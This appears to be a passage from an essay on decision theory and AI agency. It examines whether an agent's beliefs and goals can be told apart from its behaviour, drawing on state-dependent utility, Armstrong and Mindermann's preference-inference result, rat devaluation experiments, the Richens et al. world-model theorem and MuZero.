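Both of them carry the umbrella, and they would still choose alike if given a new option. A taxi worth 8 to Clara in rain and 5 in dry weather would be worth 20 and 3.125 to Hugo, and both would value it at 6.5 overall. Hugo thinks rain is unlikely but, compared with Clara, gives four times as much weight to outcomes in rain as to outcomes in dry weather. The two differences cancel because Hugo's probability times his weight is 0.2 × 2.5 for rain and 0.8 × 0.625 for dry weather, and both equal Clara's probability of 0.5.

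### Utilities that depend on the state

Decision theorists use "state" for the part of the world that the agent is uncertain about, which here is the weather. Hugo's utilities are state-dependent, because carrying an umbrella is worth more to him in one state than in the other. An observer can turn any rational agent into a Hugo. Let p be the agent's probabilities and u its utilities, and let q be any other set of probabilities that does not rule out a state the agent thinks possible. The observer then gives each outcome x a new utility in each state s:

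new utility of x in s = (p(s) ÷ q(s)) × u(x)

Multiplying this by q(s) gives p(s) × u(x), so every option keeps its expected utility. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane examined the problem in *State-dependent utilities* (1990). *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains that if an agent considers an event neither certain nor impossible, its choices are consistent with any probability for that event strictly between 0 and 1.

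Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent's choices can determine its probabilities, but only if each outcome is assumed to have the same utility in every state, as arriving dry with an umbrella does for Clara. Under that assumption, if the choices meet conditions Savage listed, exactly one set of probabilities explains them as maximising expected utility. Hugo makes the same choices as Clara, so he meets Savage's conditions too. Choices therefore cannot confirm the assumption that favours her probabilities over his.

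Baccelli illustrates this with exchange rates, following Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose twice as much money is always worth twice as much to a trader, and an election will affect the pound. If the Reds win, a pound will buy one dollar, and if the Blues win, it will buy two. The trader is indifferent between $100 if the Reds win and $100 if the Blues win. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whoever wins concludes that she thinks the parties equally likely to win. But she must also be indifferent between £200 if the Reds win and £100 if the Blues win. An observer who assumes instead that a pound is worth the same to her whoever wins concludes that she gives the Reds a one in three chance.

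The difference between beliefs and goals matters when one person's beliefs have to be combined with another's wishes. The economist Jacques Drèze mentions the common view that medical decisions should use the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities. A doctor who saw a patient refuse an operation would need to know whether the patient feared the result or merely overestimated the risk.

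We might try to avoid state-dependence by describing outcomes more fully, so that "dry under an umbrella in the rain" and "dry with an umbrella in the sun" count as different outcomes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses utility in this broad way, to represent everything an agent ultimately cares about. But then no outcome occurs in both kinds of weather, so the observer can't assume that any outcome has the same value in both. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can then fit expected utility theory, since we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way.

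### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which desirability is value as news, leaves a different kind of freedom. It has no separate states and outcomes. Every event E, including each of the agent's own actions, has a probability P(E) and a desirability V(E). If getting no news has a desirability of 0, an observer can pick a number c and replace both functions:

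P′(E) = P(E) × (1 + c × V(E))

V′(E) = V(E) ÷ (1 + c × V(E))

This is one form of the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, named after Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Suppose a holidaymaker gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each, with desirabilities of −1 and 1. With c = 0.5, we get:

| Event | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
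| Dry weather | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Rain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The holidaymaker now looks like an optimist who strongly dislikes rain. The new probabilities still add to 1, and the average desirability is still 0. Each new desirability depends only on the old one and rises with it, so all events stay in the same order of preference. Since actions are events, the holidaymaker makes the same choices.

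The probabilities can vary less here than with state-dependent utility, because 1 + c × V(E) has to be positive for every event. If the holidaymaker's desirabilities range from −1 to 1, c can be anything between −1 and 1. If she also considers events as bad as −5 and as good as 5, c must lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and her probability for dry weather between 0.4 and 0.6. If an agent's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0, and the probabilities cannot vary.

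The transformation can also produce strange beliefs. Suppose Clara is as likely to carry her umbrella as to leave it. If we measure her utilities from their average of 5.5 and set c at 0.1, she still prefers to carry it in the transformed account. But in that account she believes the chance of rain is 50% if she carries it and 24% if she doesn't, as though leaving it at home were a sign of good weather. Most observers would reasonably reject this account, but they would be relying on what they know about people's beliefs, not on her choices.

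Some AI researchers use a simpler method to argue that beliefs and values are "dual". They choose an event, such as rain, and double the probability of every possible world in which it happens. They then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and halve the utility of whatever happens in the worlds with rain. For Clara, the probability of rain rises to two thirds. Carrying the umbrella is now worth 3 in rain and 6 in dry weather, which averages 4, and leaving it averages 3.33. Both averages are two thirds of what they were, so she still carries the umbrella.

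The new utility must depend on the weather as well as the outcome, because arriving dry with an umbrella is now worth 3 in one kind of weather and 6 in the other. The recipe is therefore a special case of state-dependent utility, and anyone who insists that utilities don't depend on the state can reject it. Some people who use the recipe also hold that capable agents do not divide neatly into beliefs and values. The recipe gives little support to that wider thesis, because it works just as well on the airport planner, which stores its beliefs and values separately.

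### Planners and rewards

So far, the observer has known that the agent maximises expected utility. People often fail to do so, and if the observer does not know how they fail, many more explanations fit their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and errors, including any false beliefs. A planner and a reward function fit an agent if together they produce its policy.

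Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always some planner that leads from one to the other. Take a man who eats salad for lunch every day. He may want to be healthy and plan well, but his behaviour also fits these pairs:

- a planner that eats salad whatever the rewards are, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for eating salad and 0 for anything else
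- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for eating salad and 0 for anything else.

He might also want to be ill, but plan so perversely that he always does the opposite of what would make him ill. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever an assistant does to help him, it is a serious mistake under some reward function that fits his behaviour. Under that function, the assistant's shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall anyone could have under any reward function.

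Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that generates them. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program that generates the policy needs only a few more instructions to generate any of the three odd pairs on the list, so those pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Similarly, adding two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward function, turns the health-loving man into his perverse twin, so preferring the simplest explanation can't distinguish what he wants from its exact opposite.

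These results assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one that expresses the true pair in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is considerably more complex than the odd ones. Their evidence is that human errors depend on many details. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such facts, and people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

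Other measures of simplicity do not help much either. For example, we could require that the planner and the reward function be about equally complex. This would exclude the odd pairs, but someone could get around this by dividing the man's situations into two groups and using one odd pair for each.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what agents tend to want or what counts as rational. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. The salad eater's friends, for example, do not seriously consider that he might want to be ill. An observer may therefore still be able to judge goals reliably, but only by using some assumptions that do not come from the agent's behaviour.

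### What further observation can reveal

An observer can learn more about an agent that can influence the state. Suppose Clara can set out early, which lowers the chance of rain on her walk from 0.5 to 0.25. If she does, a better raincoat, which matters only if it rains, counts half as much in her decisions. Sunglasses, which matter only if it is dry, count one and a half times as much, because the chance of dry weather has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. An observer could measure both changes by offering her lotteries over departure times and equipment.

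Suppose the observer suspects that Clara has Hugo's beliefs and utilities. To produce the same changes, her chance of rain would have to fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and her chance of dry weather would have to rise from 0.8 to 1.2. No probability can be greater than 1, so the observer can reject this explanation. Only an initial 0.5 chance of rain fits the changes.

This is the idea behind Drèze's solution, which he first developed in 1958. It requires that the agent's actions not change its other preferences. If getting up early made Clara hate the rain more, the calculation would fail. The agent must also be able to shift the probabilities in enough different ways. Drèze's example is a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores and faces three possibilities: no storm, a storm with minor damage, and a storm that breaks the mast. He can take on a volunteer crew, which makes a broken mast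 less likely but doesn't change the chance of a storm. His choices about the crew therefore reveal how he compares the two kinds of damage, but not how he compares a storm with a calm crossing.

Drèze uses information to make that comparison. The sailor can wait for tomorrow's forecast before deciding, and the weather office supplies the probability of each forecast. Clara and Hugo show why that probability is essential. Suppose both know that the office forecasts rain on 80% of the days when rain is coming and on 20% of the days when it isn't. After a forecast of rain, Clara's probability of rain rises to 0.8 and Hugo's to 0.5. She then values carrying the umbrella at 6 and leaving it at 2, while he values them at 9.375 and 3.125. Both value carrying it three times as much as leaving it, and no further evidence would make their choices differ from each other.

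Before the forecast, Clara thought there was a 50% chance that the office would predict rain, while Hugo thought the chance was 32%. If the observer knows that the agent accepts the office's own figure of 50%, she can rule out Hugo's probabilities. Drèze admits that the full conditions for separating beliefs from utilities are unlikely to hold in many situations, perhaps most. Baccelli agrees that an agent's influence over the state can be enough to separate the two, but denies that it is necessary. He also argues that this problem affects expected utility theory more than its rivals. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli argues that any complete solution must draw on preferences that go beyond choices.

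An observer could also watch the agent in several environments. Suppose an experimenter turns on a sprinkler if a random draw comes up "rain", which has a 3 in 10 chance. If Clara and Hugo both accept these odds, Clara leaves the umbrella, because leaving it is worth 7 to her and carrying it 6. Hugo carries it, because carrying it is worth 7.125 to him and leaving it 4.375. Armstrong and Mindermann report a more general result by Amin and Singh (2016) that an observer who sees an agent act optimally in enough different environments can work out its reward function, except for its scale and zero point.

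The experiment works because the observer knows what the agent believes about the odds. Otherwise, if Hugo left his umbrella, she could not tell whether he had Clara's utilities or had his own and thought the draw was rigged. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about irrational agents. The planner may make different mistakes in each environment, so watching the agent in more environments gives the observer a longer policy, but she can still split it into a planner and a reward in many ways.

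Researchers who infer beliefs and goals from recorded behaviour therefore build in assumptions about how the two fit together. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to infer both for simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences among 24 places, such as a favourite kind of destination, and may falsely believe that some of the places are closed. The network receives only the pedestrian's past and present routes. It estimates the preferences and beliefs separately, then combines them with the present route to predict the destination. A user can edit either estimate. When the researchers changed the estimated preferences to another kind of activity, the predicted destinations shifted towards places suited to it. Marking a place as closed in the estimated beliefs lowered its predicted probability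 of being the destination.

The network learned to distinguish beliefs from desires using the true answers that the simulator supplied during training. Doering and colleagues note that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states, and they do not claim that beliefs and desires can be inferred from behaviour alone. Their network's main clue to a false belief is that a pedestrian has stopped visiting a place she used to visit often. A real pedestrian might have stopped because she grew tired of the place, but the simulated pedestrians' tastes never change.

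### Is there always a fact to find?

If no choice can distinguish Clara from Hugo, we might doubt that they really differ. Philosophers called constructivists hold that probabilities and utilities only summarise an agent's preferences. Patrick Maher described talk of them as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this view, Clara's and Hugo's numbers are two summaries of the same preferences, and there is no hidden split between beliefs and goals for the observer to find.

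Realists think that degrees of belief are real psychological states that help to cause preferences. They have to explain which differences between the numbers used to describe those states reflect real differences, since some may be like the difference between measuring a table in inches and in centimetres. In expected utility theory, beliefs and utilities are independent, so any set of probabilities can go with any set of utilities. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Edward Elliott proposes that two descriptions are equivalent only if we can translate the probabilities and the utilities independently, by a fixed rule for each, without changing the resulting preferences.

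Multiplying every probability by ten passes the test, and so does replacing each probability p with 10 to the power p and combining the results by multiplication. The step from Clara to Hugo fails. Clara's utility of 6 for carrying an umbrella becomes 15 in rain and 3.75 in dry weather, and no fixed rule for rewriting utilities can turn one number into two. Elliott concludes that state-dependent descriptions of this kind represent a different psychology, even though they predict the same preferences. Attitudes to risk can also hide a difference in belief. One gambler may be 50% sure of winning, while another is only 25% sure but likes risk enough to give winning a weight of 50%.

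Elliott's test explains what a realist should say but does not show that realism is true of people. The case is easier to make for a machine, because an engineer could build Clara and Hugo as two programs, one storing 0.5 in memory and the other 0.2. The engineer could then overwrite both numbers with 0.3, without having to persuade either program to accept the odds. As in the sprinkler experiment, the Clara program would leave its umbrella at home and the Hugo program would carry its own.

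### Opening the program

If the split between beliefs and goals can make a difference inside a machine, we can look for it there. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which one action fits two different combinations of beliefs and goals. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and be judging by the odds of the cards. Or she may think his confidence means he has the tens, and want him to win because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego.

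In this hand, the two explanations give Alice opposite goals and different beliefs, and both lead her to call. But we could tell them apart by reading her code. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this evidence depends on a variable named "chance of winning" representing what its name suggests, and that a brain has no variable names. A trained neural network has none either, so researchers have to look for its goals and knowledge by probing its internal activity.

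Sometimes a program no longer contains the split. A programmer who wanted to save time could multiply Clara's utilities by her probabilities in advance and store only the products:

| | Rain | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Hugo's program would reduce to the same table. An inspector could still see that the agent prefers to have the umbrella in rain and not to have it in dry weather. But she could not tell how much of the weight on rain came from its probability and how much from its importance, because the program does not record this.

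Such an agent can still learn. When it hears the forecast of rain, it multiplies the rain column by 0.8 and the dry column by 0.2. The totals become 3 and 1, the same ratio Clara and Hugo reached by updating their beliefs. But it cannot use the bare statement that the chance of rain is 0.3, because it has no probability of rain to replace. So an agent can respond correctly to evidence without containing a belief and a goal that an inspector could find separately.

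Cryptography suggests a more extreme case, in which two programs with different splits between beliefs and goals are made to look alike. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* scrambles a program into another that gives the same output for every input. If two programs of equal size compute the same function, no efficient inspector can tell which scrambled version came from which original with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Known constructions rest on unproven mathematical assumptions.

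Suppose an engineer writes Clara and Hugo as programs that respond identically to every input, pads the shorter one until they are the same size, and obfuscates both. No efficient inspector should then be able to tell which agent thinks rain is likely and which cares more about it. This is an inference from the definition of obfuscation, not a theorem about beliefs and goals. It also requires that neither program accept a stated probability of rain as an input, because the two would act differently if given a value such as 0.3.

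There is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to scramble a network this thoroughly. Even deliberate obfuscation would hide nothing from an engineer who had kept the original code.

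## Does general competence require knowledge that can serve many goals?

The program that stores only Clara's utilities multiplied by her probabilities works well enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella. But if she asks it whether to hang out her washing, someone would have to supply the chance of rain again, because the program no longer contains it. This loss doesn't matter much for a program with one job, but a program with thousands of jobs probably needs to keep its beliefs separate. This suggests that any capable agent needs knowledge that can serve many goals.

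### The argument from flexibility

The argument runs as follows:

1. To achieve hard goals in varied situations, an agent has to pursue subgoals that it has never pursued before.
2. The same facts matter to many different subgoals.
3. The agent cannot learn those facts again for each new subgoal, because learning takes time and some mistakes are fatal.
4. So a capable agent must be able to change its subgoals and go on using what it already knows.

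Suppose an agent that runs a paperclip company learns, while delivering an order, that a certain bridge floods in heavy rain. The same fact matters when it chooses a site for a warehouse or takes an injured driver to hospital. If it had stored only the rule "don't send paperclips over the bridge when it rains", it would have to discover the flooding again on the way to hospital.

An agent could have a large stock of skills, each with the necessary knowledge built in, and handle new situations by using them in a new order. This works as long as the world stays much as it was when the agent acquired them. But if a bridge collapses, for example, every skill that involves crossing it needs correcting, and each will need its own correction unless the skills share a record of the bridge.

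The conclusion covers only the case where the goal changes and the knowledge stays the same. When the knowledge changes instead, subgoals *should* depend on it, as with Hume's man who longed for a fruit.

### From subgoals to final goals

An agent could switch freely among subgoals and still have one final goal that nobody could change. In Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a reason to think that such an agent's knowledge would also serve other final goals. He was answering the objection, made against the orthogonality thesis, that agents that want resources for their own sake will always be better at acquiring them than agents that want them for making paperclips.

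Yudkowsky describes a long chain of subgoals. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible needs matter, so it explores space. To explore space it builds probes, to build probes it gathers titanium, to gather titanium it lays rails for a cart, and to lay the rails it moves a controller upward. Each step has to avoid spoiling the steps it serves. Nearly all the thinking goes into problems such as how to build a probe, and these would be much the same, and about as hard, if the agent only wanted to hoard matter. Arbital gives a household example, in which fetching milk from the refrigerator to drink it is not vastly harder than fetching it as an end in itself.

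An agent that can gather titanium to make paperclips therefore already knows almost everything it would need to gather titanium as a final goal. The same is true of anything else it can pursue as a means. This covers a great many possible final goals, but perhaps not all, since an agent that has never had a use for poetry may know nothing about it.

But Yudkowsky's claim is about how hard a goal is to pursue, and an agent might know how to pursue a goal even if nobody can make it adopt that goal. The subgoals he describes also depend partly on the final goal. The agent wants matter "in a way that doesn't stop me from making paperclips with it". He expects an efficient planner to ignore such conditions most of the time, because the best way to lay rails hardly depends on what the cart will carry. It would check them when a choice could have large consequences. Even if a complicated final goal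 made planning take 5% more effort, he argues, a competent agent would put in the extra effort. An engineer who replaced the final goal would still have to make the agent work out its subgoals again, or they would keep the conditions that served the old goal.

### The cost of storing every pairing

A second argument for reusable knowledge is that it takes less storage. Suppose an agent has 1,000 facts and 1,000 goals. Storing them separately takes 2,000 entries, while storing what each fact implies for each goal may take as many as 1,000,000. With the second method, the agent may also have to correct 1,000 entries when a fact changes, instead of one.

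The million entries are an upper limit, because most facts are irrelevant to most goals. If each fact mattered to only ten goals, the second agent would need 10,000 entries. The first agent needs less memory but more time, since it has to work out what the facts imply whenever it acts. The rules of chess fit on a page, but finding a good move from the rules alone takes enormous calculation, so a sensible agent stores some of its conclusions.

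An agent can also make this saving when its facts and goals are stored mixed together. The heater that stored the sum and difference of its target and its reading needed two registers, as many as it would have needed to store the target and reading themselves. An agent could similarly mix 1,000 facts and 1,000 goals across 2,000 registers. The argument favours agents whose information amounts to a set of facts and a set of goals, however they store it.

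Robotics researchers had a related dispute in the 1980s. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed giving a robot a "universal plan", which specifies what to do in every situation the robot might meet on the way to a goal, so that it could respond to a surprise without stopping to plan again. Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that such plans would usually be far too big. If a robot distinguishes situations by 20 yes-or-no features, the plan has to cover about a million possible situations, and with 40 features it has to cover about a trillion. Each plan also serves only one goal, so the robot would need another plan for a new goal.

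Some universal plans don't need a separate entry for each situation. The rule "If the door is shut, open it" covers half of them. But most plans can't be shortened much by such rules. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ situations, and if the robot has two possible actions, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ plans. There are fewer than 2 to the power L descriptions shorter than L bits, so most plans for a robot with 20 features need a description about a million bits long.

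This result is weaker than it looks, because "most plans" assign actions to situations more or less at random. Useful plans in an orderly world have much more structure, and some may be short. But a short plan that works in a million situations would probably have to rely on the same regularities that a world model contains. A robot can also store ready-made plans for its everyday goals and a world model for the others. Ginsberg's objection therefore makes it unlikely that a capable agent could rely on ready-made plans alone, but it doesn't rule out one whose goals and knowledge are merged in much of its everyday behaviour.

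### Changing what a rat wants

Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to test animals for independent change. They teach an animal to press a lever for a certain food, then make the food less attractive and see whether the animal presses less. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers trained mice to press for one flavour of a liquid food. Before each test, they gave the mice 45 minutes to drink either that flavour or another one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

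During the test, pressing the lever produced nothing, so the mice could not discover by tasting the food that they no longer wanted what the lever gave. They had to combine what they had learned in training, that this lever gives this flavour, with what they wanted now.

A mouse might press less because it is full and sleepy. Researchers can rule this out by using two levers with different rewards, as in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*. In that study, the researchers let rats eat one reward until the rats tired of it, then offered both levers for five minutes without delivering food. The rats pressed less on the lever for the reward they had tired of, whether or not the researchers had previously given them cocaine.

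Animals don't always pass this test, because long practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit, as *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats with 16 training sessions pressed a lever less after devaluation, but rats with two, eight or 31 sessions did not. Rats working the same lever can therefore pass or fail depending on how much training they have had, so independent change may hold for only some of an agent's behaviour.

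Devaluation makes a rat want something less, but Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, made rats want something they had always hated. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A different lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

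Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies respond as though they were short of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any salt. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not rise, and they kept ignoring the third lever. When the researchers tested the rats again five days later, after their sodium had returned to normal, the attraction had partly reversed, although the rats had not tasted the strong salt solution in the meantime.

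A rat that had stored only "this lever is bad" would have needed to taste the salt in its new state before changing its behaviour. These rats must have stored something about what the lever led to and combined it with a need they had never felt. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier experiments with a similar result, in which sodium-deprived rats sought out bitter or sour flavours they had once tasted mixed with salt. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training their rats with the sugar lever may have helped make the salt lever attractive.

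In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that increases in recently active neurons. In reward-related parts of the brain, Fos rose most when a sodium-deprived rat saw the salt lever, and less when a deprived rat saw no lever. This suggests where the brain combines the cue and the need, but doesn't show whether it stores them in different places.

The rats' flexibility also has limits. Salt appetite is one of a small number of drives that evolution has given them, and the injections strengthened that existing drive. No injection could have made them want to stack levers in order of height. The experiment shows that an animal can keep its knowledge when one of its wants reverses, but not that it can take on any goal.

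### What an agent that accepts many goals must know

Part of the informal argument from flexibility has a mathematical counterpart. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. They also show how to extract the model from the agent's behaviour.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent has at least two possible actions and can see exactly which state it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the chance that an action will lead from one state to another never changes. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, meaning that it receives a goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a set of alternative sequences, any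 of which would achieve it. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

Two numbers, a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ, describe how competent the agent is. For each goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 40% of the time.

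Let P be the true chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that for n greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate of P that satisfies:

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent handles goals of depth 51 as well as possible, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 would need to handle goals of depth 101 to guarantee the same accuracy. For any failure rate below 1, the estimate can be as accurate as one likes if the goals are deep enough. When the failure rate δ is small and the depth n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

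Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the error for the first of these agents could be as large as 0.02. The agent may therefore know nothing about an event that happens one time in a hundred and still achieve its goals as well as the theorem requires.

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose that pressing a lift button brings the lift 70% of the time, and we want to learn this from a robot's behaviour. We give the robot the goal of going to the button and pressing it, ten times in all, and having the lift come either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must choose between these two outcomes at the start. We then repeat the experiment with different values of r.

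| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | What the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than r |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than r |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most r |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most r |

An ideal robot changes its choice when r goes from 6 to 7, which means the chance that the button works is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, the change would come at 70 and narrow the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. An imperfect robot might change its choice a little early or late, so we would learn less from it. By repeating the procedure for every action and state, we can extract the whole world model from the robot's choices alone.

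Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. Even so, the average error in the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals must all be achieved in the next step. To call the lift at once, a robot needs to know only that pressing the button is more likely to work than knocking on the doors. It would behave the same way whether the chances were 0.7 and 0.1 or 0.3 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can derive useful bounds on the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal.

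### How far the theorem reaches

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a world model. They assume an agent that accepts many goals as inputs. This assumption matters as much as their result for whether goals and knowledge can be fused, because such an agent's goals can already change while the rest of it stays the same. They do not show that a capable agent has to work this way.

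A defender of the flexibility argument could try to fill the gap by pointing out that an agent with a fixed final goal still sets itself subgoals. Perhaps some part of the agent receives those subgoals as inputs, and the theorem might apply to that part. This is plausible for an agent that plans in stages, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that every capable agent contains such a part, or that the part would be good at enough deep subgoals to meet the theorem's conditions.

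The theorem is also compatible with a good deal of entanglement between goals and knowledge. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The agent could, for example, be a vast table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. The table would contain enough information to recover the 0.7 chance that the lift button works, but that number would not appear anywhere in it. A user could easily change the agent's goals, but if the button became less reliable, an engineer would have to correct a huge number of entries to update its knowledge.

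Clara and Hugo were impossible to tell apart because the observer didn't know how much each of them cared about outcomes in the rain. The theorem avoids this problem if the observer can set the goal and the goal is either achieved or not, because then no unknown preference can cancel a difference in belief. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent in its environment, so their procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities. They add that if we assume instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Under either assumption, the method depends on the agent pursuing the goals it is given. If it had some other aim and gave misleading answers, the extracted model would be wrong.

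A capable agent must also cope with many kinds of situation, as well as pursue many goals. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with more situations takes more knowledge. An agent may know that two things tend to change together, and achieve any goal it is given, without knowing which causes the other. But it needs to know which is the cause if someone later changes one of them directly. In an earlier paper, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. The theorem about goals also applies only to environments the agent can fully observe, which excludes most of the real world.

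### What flexibility costs

Even if reusable knowledge is useful, an agent may be better off with less of it. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes "orthogonality in design", which means that someone could build an intelligent agent for any goal, from "orthogonality at runtime", which means that a finished agent can switch between arbitrary goals while running. Several readers pointed out that only the first is the orthogonality thesis, and Millidge agreed that the second needs another name. Orthogonality at runtime is close to what independent change requires of goals.

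Millidge describes a fully flexible agent as having a world model, a planner and a reward function, each of which an engineer could replace without changing the others. He argues that such an agent needs a great deal of computation, because it has to work out the consequences of its options again at every step. Many trained agents avoid this computation by learning directly which actions are good, or how good each situation is. In effect, they do the planning during training, but for only one reward, so what they have learned may be useless or even harmful if the reward changes.

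Flexibility also requires more memory. An agent that might have to pursue any goal should remember everything, since any fact could turn out to matter. An agent trained for a single reward can ignore whatever doesn't affect that reward, but Millidge notes that it can't recover the information later. He sees full separation of goals from knowledge as one end of a scale, along which designs give up flexibility for efficiency. Humans and today's neural networks are somewhere in between.

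This differs from the storage argument, in which keeping facts and goals apart saves memory, because the two assume different numbers of goals. One shared set of facts takes less memory than separate sets of conclusions for 1,000 goals, but an agent with only one goal can discard the facts and keep the conclusions, just as a postman who always walks the same round doesn't need a map of the city.

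How much a capable agent must separate its goals from its knowledge therefore depends on how many goals it is likely to have and how much they have in common. Nobody needs an agent that can pursue every possible goal. One of Millidge's readers suggested that large models trained on human text can pursue any goal a human might plausibly have, a limited but enormous range. The flexibility argument requires only that the agent's knowledge can serve the subgoals it will need. An agent could meet that requirement and still be unable to use its knowledge for a goal that its training gave it no reason to consider.

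### What MuZero knows

DeepMind's MuZero shows how far an agent can get by learning only what matters to one goal. It plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and has set records on Atari video games. It looks ahead using a model it learns itself, whereas its predecessor, AlphaZero, used a perfect simulator of each game.

MuZero's model turns the current position into a list of numbers. For each possible move, it calculates a new list for the resulting position and predicts the reward for that move. From each list, it also predicts MuZero's next move and the position's *value*, the total reward expected from there. During training, MuZero compares its predictions of reward, value and moves with what happened in play and with the results of its searches. It doesn't have to reconstruct the board or the screen. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the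 change from one state to the next has no training target of its own.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) offers an explanation of why this can work. A model is *value equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives the right values for all of them, no matter what else it gets wrong. Suppose a robot earns rewards only for delivering parcels quickly, and two corridors lead to the post room in the same time. A value-equivalent model can treat them as the same corridor, even if only one has a fire extinguisher. The robot can use this model to deliver parcels, but not to find the extinguisher in a fire. This would be true even if the model gave the right value for every possible policy, because those values would measure only parcel delivery.

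MuZero's knowledge is narrower still. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 copies of MuZero on three simple games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They then tested how well each copy predicted the reward from different sequences of moves. For the moves MuZero itself would make, the predictions were very accurate one or two steps ahead but worsened further ahead. The less likely MuZero was to make a sequence of moves, the larger the errors were.

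In the pole and spacecraft games, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same program learned later. He and colleagues point out that this limits how much MuZero can gain by planning. If a good policy doesn't score well in the model, searching the model more deeply won't find that policy.

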